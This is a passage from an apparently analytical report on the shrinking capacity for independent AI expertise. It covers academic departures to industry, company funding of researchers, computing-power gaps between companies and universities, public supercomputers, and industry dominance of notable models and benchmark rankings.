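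The effect came from tenured professors who left four to six years before the students graduated, often before the students had arrived. A one-standard-deviation increase in these departures (a fairly typical difference between universities and years) was associated with nearly 5% fewer AI founders. The start-ups that were founded raised about 20% less early funding. Departures in the three years before graduation had no significant effect, and neither did departures of untenured professors.

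Gofman and Jin argue that the students missed out on specialised knowledge. The timing fits this, because students whose professors left late in their degrees had already had a chance to learn from them. The effect was also stronger for master's and doctoral students, and when the departing professors worked on deep learning.

They checked several other explanations. Local economic trouble is an unlikely cause, because 87% of the founders started their companies in a different city from their university. A general decline at the university is also unlikely, since departures did not affect start-ups in other areas of information technology. The best doctoral students did not seem to go elsewhere, judging by how many holders of prestigious AI fellowships still enrolled. These checks are weaker evidence than an experiment, and a university whose AI group was already declining for some other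 reason could still produce the same pattern.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarises an earlier version of the study, which covered 221 departures and 363 founders and found a drop of 13%. The version the *Journal of Finance* published in 2024 covered more founders and found an effect less than half as large. Start-ups are also a poor measure of independent expertise. The study's finding about teaching is more relevant. Students learn less about a fast-moving subject when the people who know it best have left, and this could affect future auditors as much as future founders.

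### Keeping both jobs

Gofman and Jin counted 211 professors in the apparent "brain drain" up to 2018, but 70 of them, a third, kept a university affiliation. Yann LeCun of New York University, for example, stepped back from full-time academic work to become the first director of Facebook's AI research laboratory.

More recent counts are hard to find. Akcigit and colleagues found that AI academics earned a growing share of their income from second jobs after about 2017. The true share is higher than they measured, because their data come from state unemployment insurance offices, and employers don't report most consulting and contract payments to those offices. Some of the 11 professors who went part-time in the 2025 Taulbee data may have taken company posts, but the data don't show whether they did.

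The case for dual affiliation is that the university keeps someone it would otherwise lose. The professor can keep supervising students and bring back knowledge that is hard to get on campus. Gonzalez described an ideal cycle in which academics spend time in industry and then return to teach what they learned. Industry experience could also help outside scrutiny, because someone who has worked with a company's largest models knows where to look for problems in the next ones.

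Gonzalez doubted that the cycle would survive. He expected most colleagues who had gone to AI companies on leave to stay there, and said he would find it very hard to give up a company's computing resources and return to students with little equipment. There is some support for his view in the Census data, where about 70% of the researchers who moved to companies were still there five years later, according to 爱范儿. But that figure covers all AI researchers who moved, many of whom never had a professorship to return to.

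A professor who stays on part-time also has less time for students. Simon Business School's *The AI brain drain*, an account of Gofman and Jin's early results, raises the question of whether the harm to students comes only from professors who leave completely or also from those who keep a post. Universities should make part-time arrangements easy if these professors teach nearly as well as full-time ones, but might do better to hire someone else if they do little beyond keeping the title.

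Professors' company jobs are a problem for independent warnings because the public may not know about them. A professor with a company contract can have excellent access to advanced AI and still be unable to discuss it. If a newspaper gives only the university title, readers could mistake an employee's reassurance for an independent opinion. Disclosing the company job would prevent that mistake, but it wouldn't remove the limits on what the professor can say.

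Academic institutions can also become entangled with companies. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) gives the example of the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto. Its faculty had included a Google vice-president and the heads of AI at Uber and Nvidia, and about a third of its funding came from industry. Abdalla and Abdalla thought the institute had said little about the ethical problems its funders caused. They accepted that the funding might not be the reason, which is fair because many institutes without company money say little too.

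### Company money on campus

Abdalla and Abdalla's main evidence is a count of technology companies' financial ties to 267 research professors in the computer science departments at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They checked the professors' CVs and websites for grants or awards from 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI. They also looked for company funding during graduate study or a postdoc, and for any past work at one of the companies, including internships.

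| Group | Direct funding, where known | Any tie, where known |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science professors | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Those working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| Those with a paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The last and most striking figure, 32 out of 33, leaves out 16 people who had written on AI ethics and whose ties were unknown. Including them, the share with a confirmed tie is 65%. The same problem affects every row. One line on a CV can establish that a professor has a tie, but ruling one out requires the complete CV, so people with company money are more likely to end up in the "known" group. Of all 267 professors, 29% had confirmed direct funding, and the true share could be anywhere from 29% to 73%.

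The ties also differ greatly in strength. A professor who did a summer internship at IBM 20 years ago counts the same as one whose laboratory runs on Google grants. Among professors who wrote about AI ethics, 58% had direct funding, the same share as among AI professors in general. Companies may have been funding AI research widely, without singling out their potential critics.

Abdalla and Abdalla also looked at 17 opinion and perspective articles on AI's effects on society in *Nature* and *Science*, and found that ten had at least one author with a past or present company tie. A later study of company funding overstates this result as 59% of papers on the subject in top AI journals, though the sample was small and neither journal specialises in AI.

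### The comparison with tobacco

The title refers to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry effort to recruit friendly scientists. In 1954, American tobacco companies placed a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with people who protected public health. They set up a research council that gave hundreds of millions of dollars to independent scientists. Much of the work was good, but most of it had nothing to do with the health effects of smoking. Lawyers often chose the projects, turning down proposals that accepted nicotine was addictive and funding research into other possible causes of lung cancer, including keeping pet birds.

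Abdalla and Abdalla see four purposes in this funding: improving the industry's image, influencing universities, shaping which questions individual scientists study and finding sympathetic academics. They argue that technology companies' money can have the same effects. For example, the companies began funding work on AI ethics as public opinion turned against them, and they sponsor the conferences where researchers discuss it. Between 2015 and 2019, all but one of the ethics workshops at NeurIPS had an organiser with a current or recent tie to a large technology company, and the remaining workshop featured four heads of AI from big banks.

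The comparison has weaknesses, and Abdalla and Abdalla admit several. Most people think technology companies have done more good than harm. The damage from a recommendation algorithm is also much harder to establish than a death from lung cancer. Abdalla and Abdalla chose the comparison partly because people already react badly to tobacco money, which helps to get attention but isn't evidence about technology companies. The tobacco companies also had one well-established fact to hide, and the paper shows no equivalent for AI.

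Historians know what the tobacco companies intended because lawsuits forced the companies to release internal documents. Abdalla and Abdalla have no such documents from technology companies and say they can't prove that the companies intended to influence academia. They claim that money can change research without anyone planning it, because academics who need grants learn which proposals succeed.

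Some academics who read early drafts objected that peer review would catch any bias. Abdalla and Abdalla reply that medical researchers have peer review too and still don't regard it as a solution to conflicts of interest. This is a good reply, since reviewers can find mistakes in a paper but can't review one that was never written because no company would pay for it.

Google has itself treated funding as a reason to doubt research. It dismissed critical research by the Campaign for Accountability because Oracle, a rival, had funded the group. By the same reasoning, Google's funding is a reason to doubt research on Google.

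### What company-funded papers look like

A larger study, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and two colleagues, 2025), measures funding by paper instead of by professor. It covers 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences between 1998 and 2022, and takes funding information from their acknowledgements, as recorded in Scopus, a commercial database of research papers. The share with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Public bodies and nonprofits funded about half of all the papers.

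These are minimum figures, since authors sometimes leave funders out and donated computing time may not appear. The study also excludes NeurIPS, because Scopus did not cover it adequately. The "Big Tech" in the title is misleading, because the researchers counted any funder that was neither public nor nonprofit. Their list had 216 companies after they merged different spellings.

Company-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, against 44 for papers with other funding and ten for those with none. The study also reports that 12% of company-funded papers had high impact, compared with 4% and 2% for the other two groups, but it calculated these figures by dividing each group's h-index by its number of papers. An h-index of 50 means that 50 papers have at least 50 citations each. A group of 100 papers with 50 citations each therefore scores 50%, while a group of 1,000 such papers has the same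 h-index but scores only 5%. The medians are much better evidence, because this method favours small groups and the company-funded group was about a fifth the size of the publicly funded one.

Even so, funding explains very little of the difference in citations between individual papers. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 between funding and citations and say it accounts for 13.3% of the variation, but the correct figure is the square of the correlation, about 1.8%. Companies may also fund groups that were already successful, and papers introducing widely used tools attract many citations whatever their scientific merit.

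The evidence for insularity is weaker still. Company-funded papers cited other company-funded papers about 2% more than papers in general did. But the same bias was stronger among publicly funded and unfunded papers, so by this measure company-funded papers were the least insular of the three groups. They also cited slightly newer work, with references averaging 4.79 years old, against 5.03 for unfunded papers.

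### Whether the money changes findings

None of these studies shows that company money changes what AI researchers conclude. Abdalla and Abdalla count ties, while Gnewuch and Ruas count citations. Neither compares the conclusions of funded and unfunded papers on the same question.

Researchers could test for funding bias directly by collecting studies of the same product or risk, such as whether a company's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. Readers who did not know the funders would classify each conclusion, and the researchers would then check whether company-funded studies were more favorable to the company. They would also need to compare methods, since a sponsor can get a flattering result by choosing an easy test.

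A difference would still not prove that money changed anyone's mind, because companies might fund people who already agreed with them. Abdalla and Abdalla cite journalists' reports of academics who received industry money after taking industry-friendly positions. A better test would follow the same researchers before and after a grant, or compare successful applicants with those who narrowly missed out, as Miserocchi and colleagues did with accepted and rejected authors. Comparing applicants would require companies to release their lists of failed applicants, which they have little reason to do.

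Nobody seems to have published a convincing test of this kind for AI. There is good evidence that industry funding biases results in other fields, including tobacco research, so it would be surprising if AI research were immune. But the effect could be small, or funding could mainly influence which questions professors study, so that a professor who reports every result honestly might still never start a study that would embarrass a funder.

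Refusing company money can also leave academics without access to the systems they want to study. Abdalla and Abdalla favour cutting financial relationships over just disclosing them, but they acknowledge that critical research is nearly impossible without access to systems that companies keep secret. They want laws forcing companies to let unaffiliated academics examine those systems.

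## Computing power inside and outside the companies

Companies have pulled furthest ahead of universities in computing power, but the size of the gap depends on the measure. Researchers have compared the models each side builds, the arithmetic needed to train them, the hardware reported in papers and the ownership of large computer clusters. For independent warnings, the amount of computing power outsiders need matters most, and it may be far less than a company has.

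### What it takes to train a model

Company models in 2021 were on average 29 times larger than academic ones, measured by number of parameters, according to the 2023 *Science* article. Parameter counts are easy to compare when developers publish them, but they are only a rough guide to computing power because a developer can train a small model on a very large amount of text. A few very large models can also raise the average.

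Training compute is a better measure. For language models, a common approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. To process one token, the model does about two operations for each parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, trained Pythia-1B, which has one billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 10⁹ × (3 × 10¹¹), or 1.8 × 10²¹ operations. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations by the same formula, roughly 21,000 times as many.

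Converting operations into money requires a chip's speed and price. Nvidia's A100, which is common in universities, can do up to 310 trillion operations a second. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) assumes that large training runs achieve about 40% of this maximum speed. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of reserving eight A100s from Amazon for five years at about $650,000, or $45 per chip per day. The table combines these figures.

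| | Pythia-1B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (operations) | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Time on four A100s | 42 days | 2,400 years |
| Rental cost | $7,500 | $157 million |

A university laboratory could manage the first. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that careful optimisation would cut the training time from 41 days to 18 on a machine that costs $85,000 to buy. They extrapolated this from a few timed training steps. Their estimate looks optimistic, because by the formula the chips would need 17 days even at full speed.

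No university acting alone could afford to train the Meta model. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports the research spending of 57 American computing departments. A department at the 90th percentile spent $45.5 million on all its research in the latest year. Training the Meta model once would cost more than three times that.

These costs cover only one successful run. They leave out salaries and all earlier experiments, which can cost more than the run itself. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), most of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to research and experiments, not final training runs.

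The formula also requires two numbers that companies now rarely disclose, so outsiders have to guess them, and their guesses may be too high. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, stated that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, and many took far fewer. The Meta model took a bit over a third of 10²⁶ operations, so it is still a reasonable yardstick.

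### The hardware behind published papers

The term "compute divide" comes from *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020), which studied 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences. After a neural network trained on graphics chips (GPUs) won the ImageNet image recognition contest in 2012, AI researchers suddenly needed much more computing power. Most other computer scientists didn't, so Ahmed and Wahed used the non-AI conferences to estimate how many papers each group would have published at AI conferences without this increase in computing needs.

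The largest technology companies published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than the estimate, and universities in the world's top 50 published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 five fewer. The early divide was therefore as much among universities as between universities and companies. Leading universities almost kept pace with the companies, often by working with them.

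The evidence that computing power caused this is weaker. Ahmed and Wahed inferred the cause from the words used in the papers, which showed that large companies were concentrating on deep learning. They did not measure anyone's hardware, and companies' data and high salaries could account for some of the change.

Besiroglu and colleagues examined hardware in 2,333 papers from the 2021 NeurIPS conference. Teams with an industry author reported equipment that was, on average, five times as powerful as academic teams' equipment. Around 30% of industry teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academic teams, although some had about the same as a university group.

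The closest recent equivalent covers different conferences. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 13,921 papers from three leading language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. For each paper, they multiplied the number of GPUs in its largest reported setup by each chip's maximum speed. The median rose from 91 trillion operations a second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, about what four A100s provide. Papers with company authors still reported more computing power than others after allowing for the year, conference and topic.

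The hardware used for the typical paper became nearly 14 times as powerful in five years, growing about 1.7-fold a year. The computing power of companies' largest machines grew faster, by 2.7-fold a year between 2019 and early 2025, according to Pilz and colleagues. Academics have therefore fallen further behind companies, although they can do much more than they could in 2020.

Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, reviewed more than 6,500 papers on large general-purpose models. They also found a median of four GPUs, but no strong link between hardware and whether the research was academic or industrial. They assigned each paper to its senior author's employer, while Chen and colleagues counted any company involvement. A professor's paper that used a company's machines through a co-author would therefore count as academic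 under Hao and Huang's method and as industry-involved under Chen's.

Missing data may matter more than the choice of method. Only 16.5% of the papers in the review by Hao and colleagues gave the number of GPUs. Where the team could compare a paper with its first author's account, 46% of these authors had used more GPUs than the paper reported and 15% had used fewer. Among the language-processing papers, 38.5% gave enough detail to calculate computing power. Studies of papers also miss work that companies don't publish, which probably includes most of their largest experiments, so the fivefold gap at NeurIPS is best read as a gap between people who publish.

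Computing power also has only a modest link to a paper's influence. Chen and colleagues found that the fifth of papers from 2020 to 2023 with the most computing power had 84% to 90% of the reported total but only 27% to 32% of the citations. Ten times as much computing power was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentile points in a paper's citation ranking. Good research is clearly possible on modest equipment, but citations measure influence on other researchers and are weak evidence of who could find a fault in a leading company's model.

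### The chips academics can use

Surveys avoid the reporting problem by asking researchers directly. In *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), 229 natural language processing researchers reported how many GPUs they could use. About 62% had fewer than eight, while 15 people had access to about 86% of the GPUs in the survey. Respondents at large companies had more than those at universities or small companies.

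Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for a few days at a time. Of the respondents, 85% had no budget for renting computing power, and 41% said their institution's cluster could not combine several machines for one job. Some waited two or three days for a turn. The team recruited people by word of mouth and social media, which may have attracted those most annoyed about their equipment, but the figure of four GPUs is close to the medians from published papers.

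Four GPUs are enough for a lot of AI research, including adapting small models and studying how they work, but not quite enough to examine a very large model. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter, or 405 gigabytes if compressed to one byte. Four 80-gigabyte A100s hold 320 gigabytes. A machine with eight of these chips holds 640 gigabytes, enough for the compressed version, and costs less than $200,000.

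Examining a large model is therefore hundreds of times cheaper than building one. A department that could never train such a model could buy the equipment to run it and test it for dangerous behaviour, if the company released it. Some questions require training a model, such as whether different data would have prevented a fault. Outsiders can study these questions on smaller models, but they can't be sure the answers hold for a model thousands of times larger.

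### Who owns the large machines

Pilz and colleagues collected public information on about 500 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. Companies' share of their total computing performance rose from under 40% to about 80%, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. The rest had mixed ownership or funding.

In 2019, the most powerful system was Summit, a US government machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that cost about $200 million. In March 2025, it was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, with 200,000 chips and an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion. The largest public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, cost $600 million and had 22% of Colossus's performance. The performance of the leading public machines still grew by a factor of 1.9 a year.

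The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. Governments are more open about their computers than companies are, so the missing systems are probably mostly corporate and the true public share is probably below 15%. Some public systems are also of no use to independent experts, such as El Capitan, which mainly does nuclear weapons research.

Epoch AI tracks chips instead of supercomputers, and uses Nvidia's disclosures, analysts' figures and companies' capital spending to estimate who owns them. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The other 29% includes chips owned by smaller cloud companies, Chinese firms and a large group of owners whom Epoch AI could not identify, so it is not a measure of the public share.

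Organizations can also use computing power they don't own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, and in principle a university could do the same. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 103,000 H100s (the A100's successor) at the end of 2023 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025, though the second figure could be anywhere from 1.25 million to 2.19 million. About half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to serving customers, which would leave roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents for research and development.

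The five leading developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks most AI computing power probably goes to purposes other than building advanced AI, so companies' ownership of nearly all the chips somewhat overstates how much they devote to it. The amount is still vast by academic standards. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At its third-quarter rate, the company spends in about ten hours what a computing department at the 90th percentile spends on research in a year.

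### Public machines

Ahmed and Wahed thought governments might have to provide a shared research cloud. The main American attempt is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in 2024 and gives researchers computing time from public centres and company donations. Allen and Taufer report that the pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026, the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a permanent operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. The award pays to set up the organisation that will run the service, so its size is a poor guide to how much computing power researchers will get.

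European countries have built some large machines for science. The table compares four public systems with Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI. It counts each of the newer European chips as one H100 and bases El Capitan's figure on its performance relative to Colossus. The comparison is rough because chips differ in the kinds of arithmetic they do best.

| Public machine | H100-equivalents | Share of OpenAI's use at the end of 2025 |
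|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, United States | 44,000 | 2.5% |
| JUPITER, Germany | 24,000 | 1.4% |
| Alps, Switzerland | 10,000 | 0.6% |
| Isambard-AI, United Kingdom | 5,400 | 0.3% |

All four together come to about 5% of what one company used. They also have to serve climate scientists, physicists and many others, whereas a company can put much of its capacity into a single project.

It looks unrealistic for public computing to catch up with the companies. In January 2025, the British government promised to expand its public AI computing twentyfold by 2030, but OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that worldwide capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that pace, a public machine without upgrades would lose about 70% of its share of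 world capacity every year.

A shared machine can still train models that no single laboratory could. Swiss public institutions used Alps to train Apertus, an open model released in 2025 with 70 billion parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens. By the formula above, training it took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixth of what Meta used for its 2024 model and about 3,500 times as many as Pythia-1B required.

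Access to public machines is uneven, as it was in Ahmed and Wahed's data. According to Allen and Taufer, the most research-intensive American universities accounted for about 71% of the users of national computing resources and roughly three-quarters of the computing time between 2014 and 2023. Besiroglu and colleagues list engineering expertise as a separate cause of the divide, since training across hundreds of chips takes dedicated staff, whom few academic groups have.

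One proposal is to give priority for publicly funded computing power to work that companies are likely to neglect, including safety research and research on how large models reach their answers. This seems a better use of public money than trying to match the companies. A few thousand chips are too few to train a rival to the leading models, but they could support the work of many auditors.

### Better algorithms

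If ideas matter more than chips, the gap in computing power should worry outsiders less. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives this view some support by crediting better algorithms with most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. McCandlish makes a similar point in a report by the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), saying that more efficient training lets a model reach a higher level with the same computing power or less.

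Anthropic has some interest in stressing its ingenuity over its hardware, since Epoch AI's figures put it well behind OpenAI in computing power at the end of 2025. But its claim fits the disclosure that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If the claim is right, computing power alone does not decide who leads.

Good ideas may not be enough for a university to keep up, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need chips. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

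Some improvements also show up only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the model for each token, might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. An academic group working near the size of Pythia-1B could test such an idea, see little benefit and drop it, while a company with a bigger budget would find the larger gain. In cases like this, the gain depends on both the algorithm and the computing power, so it makes little sense to attribute it to one or the other.

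The best algorithms are also increasingly private. Google published the transformer, so anyone could build on it. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on unusually close access to the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers. That is a normal commercial motive, and METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. But the redactions prevent other outside experts from checking the reasoning, and those experts may not know which methods produced the models they are trying to understand.

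Companies have started to share some results. Kaplan's article includes a chart of Anthropic's pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. OpenAI published its own chart two weeks earlier. Outsiders can tell from these charts that the models improved and roughly when, but not how.

### Computing power as research labour

Until recently, more chips made a company's researchers more productive but did not replace them. AI systems now do part of the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

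Taken literally, the figure means that people led the other 74% of the work and Claude added about 35% to that, as if the company had hired a third more researchers. The real effect could be much smaller, because Anthropic relied on ratings by its own models, and Claude may have led the easier work or projects that nobody would otherwise have done. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure what it showed.

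Even a modest effect makes head counts less useful. Each additional copy of a model needs chips to run on, so a company can now buy research labour by buying or renting computing power. It could expand its research without hiring any new PhDs, and the expansion would not appear in the Taulbee Survey. Universities could keep all their professors and graduates and still fall behind. The figures in the previous two sections therefore probably understate the gap in research capacity, and by more each year if the trend continues.

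Outside experts can use AI systems too, and some may gain more from them than company staff do, because a model that can write and debug code for a large cluster provides some of the engineering help that universities lack. But running many copies for weeks is expensive, and most of the academics surveyed in 2024 had no money for rented computing.

Companies also get the best models first. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's charts include three internal models from August, September and November 2026 that it had not released by early December. The November model was markedly more capable than the best public Claude model. An outside auditor using the public model would have a weaker assistant than the people who built the system being audited.

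AI labour could also reduce the number of people who know about a problem. An experiment that once took a team of six might need only one supervisor, so fewer employees would see a worrying result firsthand.

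## Who builds the leading models and tops the benchmarks

Companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% by 2021, according to a 2023 *Science* article by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson. For each year, they took the ten models with the most parameters, calculated the share built by companies, and averaged it over three years. The 2021 figure therefore covers about 30 models, of which perhaps one came from outside industry. Averaging makes sense with so few models, since a single one would otherwise move the share by ten points, but it also makes the change look smoother than it was.

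The article also tracked 20 benchmarks, for tasks such as recognising images and translating text, and measured how long each kind of team held the best result. Companies, alone or with universities, held it 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% from 2020. In sentiment analysis, where a model judges the emotional tone of a text, universities working alone led 77% of the time until 2017 and not at all from 2020.

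This method gives companies credit for every joint record, even if only one company employee worked with a large university group. It also weights records by how long they stood, so one that lasted two years counts more than several that lasted a month each. But the same rules applied to both periods, so joint work explains the rise only to the extent that it became more common.

### The notable models of 2025

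Epoch AI's list of notable models is the closest current equivalent to the list of largest models, though it is based on influence and performance as well as scale. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, Stanford HAI attributes 87 to companies, one to a university, five to companies and universities together, and two to other organisations. Including the joint models, companies had a part in 92 of the 95, or 97%.

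A few companies also produce much of industry's output. The table lists some of the leading organisations in 2025 and their totals since 2014. A joint model counts once for each organisation involved.

| Organisation | Notable models, 2025 | Notable models, 2014–25 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19 | 59 |
| Google | 12 | 191 |
| Alibaba | 11 | 25 |
| Anthropic | 7 | 13 |
| Tsinghua University | 4 | 26 |
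| Meta | 3 | 86 |
| ByteDance | 3 | 10 |
| Nvidia | 2 | 29 |
| Allen Institute for AI | 1 | 12 |
| Baidu | 1 | 13 |

OpenAI, Google and Alibaba produced 42 of the 95 models. Anthropic produced seven and xAI five, bringing the total for the five companies to 54, or 57%. American organisations had a part in 50 models and Chinese ones in 30.

Industry dominates the list of notable models, but the leading companies can change within a few years. Google produced nearly a quarter of all notable models between 2014 and 2025 but only 13% of those in 2025. Meta, which ranked second over the whole period, produced three in 2025, while more than half of Anthropic's total came that year.

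Universities have declined just as clearly. Stanford University had 26 notable models over the period, as many as Tsinghua, but it isn't among the 20 organisations that Stanford HAI lists for 2025. The list includes four academic institutions: Tsinghua with four models, the University of Illinois with three, and the Hong Kong Polytechnic University and a research institute of the Chinese University of Hong Kong with one each. Since only one model that year came from academia alone, these institutions must have built nearly all of theirs with companies or other partners.

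### How Epoch's list could favour companies

Epoch AI has changed its criteria in a way that probably helps companies. A 2024 version of its *Epoch Database Guide* had no criterion based on cost, but Epoch AI had added one by January 2025. The threshold can now be 1% of the most expensive model's cost, so it rises as companies spend more. At the rental prices used in the previous section, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B alone would put the threshold at about $1.6 million.

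A public institution with a national supercomputer can meet this criterion. By the same calculation, training Switzerland's Apertus would have cost about $26 million.

Epoch AI's way of finding models could also favour companies, because it monitors news coverage and releases from the main AI developers. It aims to add the most prominent models within days, but others can take months. Stanford HAI used a copy of Epoch's list from 12 February 2026, so a university model from late 2025 could easily have been missing. Epoch's coverage is also weaker in specialised areas such as audio generation, where a small team has a better chance of setting a record than in general language models.

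A company that releases something new every few weeks can also collect many entries in Epoch's data, while a university group that spends two years on one good model gets one. When a developer publishes several versions of a model, Epoch prefers the one that used the most computing power, but it also includes others that are notable in their own right.

These biases would have to be very large to change the overall result. Epoch found only eight models built outside companies or jointly with them, and it would have to have missed another 14 for industry's share to fall from 92% to 80%.

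### From specialised models to general ones

Most of the benchmarks in the *Science* article tested a single task, and a research group could take the lead with a model it had designed for that task. Now a company can lead in mathematics, coding and translation at the same time with one very good general-purpose model.

The older tests also stopped being useful for ranking the best models. Stanford HAI reports that leading models match or exceed human performance on ImageNet and on two long-running language tests, SuperGLUE and MMLU. Once every leading model scores near the maximum, the remaining differences may be mostly noise.

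The harder benchmarks that replaced earlier ones haven't stayed difficult for long. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions meant to be difficult for AI, the best models gained 30 percentage points in a year. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test.

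Arena, a public website, avoids a fixed set of questions. Its users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and Arena turns the votes into scores similar to Elo ratings in chess. By the standard Elo formula, a model that is *d* points ahead should win this share of votes:

expected share = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

In early 2023, OpenAI's best model scored 1,322 and Google's 1,117, so OpenAI's should have won about 76% of the votes between them. By March 2026, Anthropic led with 1,503, followed by xAI with 1,495, Google with 1,494 and OpenAI with 1,481. Anthropic's model should have won only about 53% of the votes against OpenAI's. The gap between the leading companies had narrowed considerably, but no university was among the leaders.

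Universities briefly led among open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In May 2023, the top open-weight model on Arena was Vicuna-13B, which university researchers had made by further training a Meta model. It scored 174 points below OpenAI's GPT-4. All the later open-weight leaders that Stanford HAI names came from companies.

### The ranking in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a widely used ranking called the Intelligence Index, which currently combines nine tests into one score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65 points (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took second place on 17 November, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 60 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 59 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The next day Google released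 Gemini 4 Neon, which Artificial Analysis (2026) found slightly better than Carbon. These three companies therefore held the top five places.

Only a few weeks earlier, when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced this version of the index on 27 October, the five best models all came from two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, and Google's best was eight points behind the leader. Models from companies also led all nine tests, with Anthropic's leading four, OpenAI's two, and those of three other companies one each.

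The gap between the best model and the best open-weight one depends heavily on the choice of tests. It was three points on the previous version of the index and 12 on the new one, although changing the version did not change the models. The older tests may have become too easy to separate good models from very good ones. Developers may also have trained their models on material close to the public questions. The new version makes such training harder by using private questions or answers for 60% of the score.

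The gap was wider than 12 points for outsiders who wanted to study a model that October, because the open-weight model in the comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had not yet been released for download. The best models whose weights were available scored 32, against 58 for the leader.

### Who writes and marks the tests

Universities and nonprofits play a much larger role in writing benchmarks than in building the models that top them. Artificial Analysis describes where the nine tests it uses come from and how it scores them.

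| Test | Weight | Main authors | Marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (long office projects) | 15% | Artificial Analysis | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models |
| AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | 15% | Artificial Analysis | OpenAI model |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (software changes) | 15% | Cognition | Automatic tests and an OpenAI model |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | 15% | Stanford University researchers and others | Automatic tests |
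| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (computing tasks) | 10% | Stanford University researchers, the Laude Institute and volunteers | Automatic tests |
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 10% | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | OpenAI model |
| CritPt v2 (physics research) | 10% | A group of physicists | Official grading server |
| AutomationBench (office software) | 5% | Zapier | Automatic checks |
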